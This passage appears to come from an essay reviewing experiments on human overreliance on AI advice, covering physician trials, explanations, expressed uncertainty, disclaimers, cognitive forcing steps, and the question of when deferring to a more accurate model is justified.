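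Experiments with language models reduce the need to rely on analogies with older machines. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

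Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. The adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger.

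The trial had no group without AI advice, so its result combines the benefit of good recommendations with the harm of bad ones, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. It is still strong evidence that a training course does not make doctors immune to bad recommendations, which is consistent with the partial success of Skitka's training. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because every doctor had taken it.

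Trials with unaltered advice have instead shown that doctors can miss most of the gain a model could offer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access.

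Doctors did better in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors and AI together did not clearly beat AI alone.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations often fail to help people spot an AI's mistakes, though many researchers hoped they would. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit, and checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the original task.

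They tested this by asking people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in large ones, which took a lot of work to solve by hand. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following them also took work.

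In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Larger payments for right answers also reduced overreliance. People evidently check when checking is easy or the reward is large, so overreliance isn't inevitable.

But the maze explanations always contained a visible mistake when the route was wrong. A language model typically supports a wrong answer with fluent reasons, which give people more to read without exposing the error. Consistent with this account, Kim and colleagues found that Theta's explanations increased people's agreement with its wrong answers.

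Three of Theta's wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement was lower with the contradictory explanations than with the consistent ones (69.7% versus 83.3%), but most people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. Software that highlighted such contradictions might help readers as the blue line helped people with the maze, though nobody tested that here.

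The best display also depends on how accurate the model is. If the model were right half the time, the agreement rates in the table of Theta's replies imply that people would get about 53% of answers right with sources alone and 48% with explanations alone. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would get 69% right with sources and 72% with explanations. Explanations give better results than sources once the model's accuracy passes about 75%.

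### Expressions of doubt and disclaimers

The confidence a model expresses can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

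A language model's expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear with the answers that are more likely to be wrong. A model that put "I'm not sure" before every answer would nearly eliminate overreliance, but it would also be useless. The experiment with first-person doubt that Passi and colleagues reviewed found a smaller effect.

Bo and colleagues compared three remedies with 400 people, who each answered two hard reasoning questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answered again. One group saw advice with a disclaimer, another saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw advice that gave guidance without stating the answer. A fourth group saw ordinary advice.

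The remedies reduced overreliance, but mostly by reducing reliance overall, so people also rejected more good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at choosing when to follow the model, and only on the reasoning questions. Highlighting had the least effect and made people like the advice less. People's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly.

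I would not put much weight on the disclaimer's success, because it rests on only two questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also cites another randomised trial in which, according to its title, "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A permanent warning also resembles the word "Verify", which was ineffective in Skitka's experiment.

### Making people think first

Designers can also try to reduce overreliance on AI by adding a step that forces people to think, such as a delay or a requirement to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call these steps *cognitive forcing functions*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

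Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which steps meant to force people to think led them to follow fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which creates a conflict for a company that wants them to keep using its product.

Forcing steps don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing step failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who probably need the help most.

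In both studies, the AI gave recommendations rather than holding an open-ended conversation. Making users answer first suits a diagnosis, but the legal assistant who wants ten cases usually has no first answer to give. Bo and colleagues tested a gentler version that suits a chatbot better, in which the model gives advice without stating an answer. People were more likely to keep their own right answers with this advice, but they took significantly longer to read it.

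### When the model is better than its user

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, whose lead author is Lujain Ibrahim, argues that overreliance must become central to research on language models and to their deployment. The paper, which cites Lee and See, warns of errors in medicine and law, loss of skill, and failures that spread when many organisations use the same model. One of its authors, Lama Ahmad, works at OpenAI.

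Ibrahim and co-authors argue that overreliance will remain a problem as models improve, because a better model's errors are harder to detect, and law and society will still require people to oversee it. They are answering the objection that the problem will shrink because, when a model is right more often than its user, the user should defer to it more, and refusing its advice becomes the more harmful mistake.

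Neither answer is enough, because errors can be harder to detect and yet so rare that checking for them isn't worth the effort, and a legal duty to oversee a machine doesn't give anyone the ability to do it. Bainbridge made the second point about plant operators in 1983.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) states the case for deference as a formula. Someone who wants the best result for their effort accepts the AI's answer when:

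AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (effort ÷ what is at stake)

Effort and stakes must be measured in the same units. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and working out an answer takes the person five minutes. If a wrong answer wastes 50 minutes, the threshold is 80% − 5/50, or 70%, and the person should accept the AI's answer even though their own is more likely to be right. If a wrong answer wastes 500 minutes, the threshold rises to 79% and they should work out the answer themselves. The formula omits the option of checking the AI's answer, which often takes less time than starting again.

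The results from Chanda and colleagues show what too little deference can cost. The paper emphasises false reliance, but its figures imply the following breakdown of the doctors' 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
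| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Doctors gave up a right answer in 17 cases where CORA was wrong, and did not adopt CORA's right answer in 61. Anyone who always copied CORA would have been right 644 times, or 87.5%, compared with the doctors' 82.6%. Overreliance did more harm than under-reliance only if each mistake it caused was more than about 3.6 times as serious as each mistake caused by under-reliance.

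Experts may be especially prone to discounting an algorithm's advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that professional forecasters gave such advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The harm in Shaw and Nave's first experiment is also not strong evidence against using a model. If people reacted the same way regardless of the model's accuracy, access to it would have raised their scores as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave also used GPT-4o, which is several generations behind GPT-6 Astra.

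The reply is right about averages, and a company that tried only to minimise overreliance could easily make its users worse off. But a model's reliability varies between questions, and deference can be common where it is least justified. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind that a sensible system would pass to a person. The model was wrong on 76 of them, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

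Deference can also keep people from noticing that it has gone too far. If everyone copies the model, nobody produces the independent answers that would reveal that it got worse after an update. This is a better argument for measuring reliance than the claim that errors become harder to see, because it applies even to a model that is usually right. The measurements should include both kinds of mistake, separately for each kind of task.

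*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, proposes that people treat an AI's answer as part of their total evidence. This often still leads to deference. Suppose a model is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, its user is right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 compared with 0.05 × 0.70), so a vague feeling that it is wrong is not enough to overrule it.

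Specific evidence can justify rejecting a model's answer even when the model is more capable than its user. A legal assistant who has searched every database and can't find a case the model cited should leave it out of the brief, however good the model's record is. Overreliance on such a model would then mean ignoring this kind of evidence, or failing to look for it when the stakes justify a search. This meaning is much closer to Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias than to a count of accepted errors.
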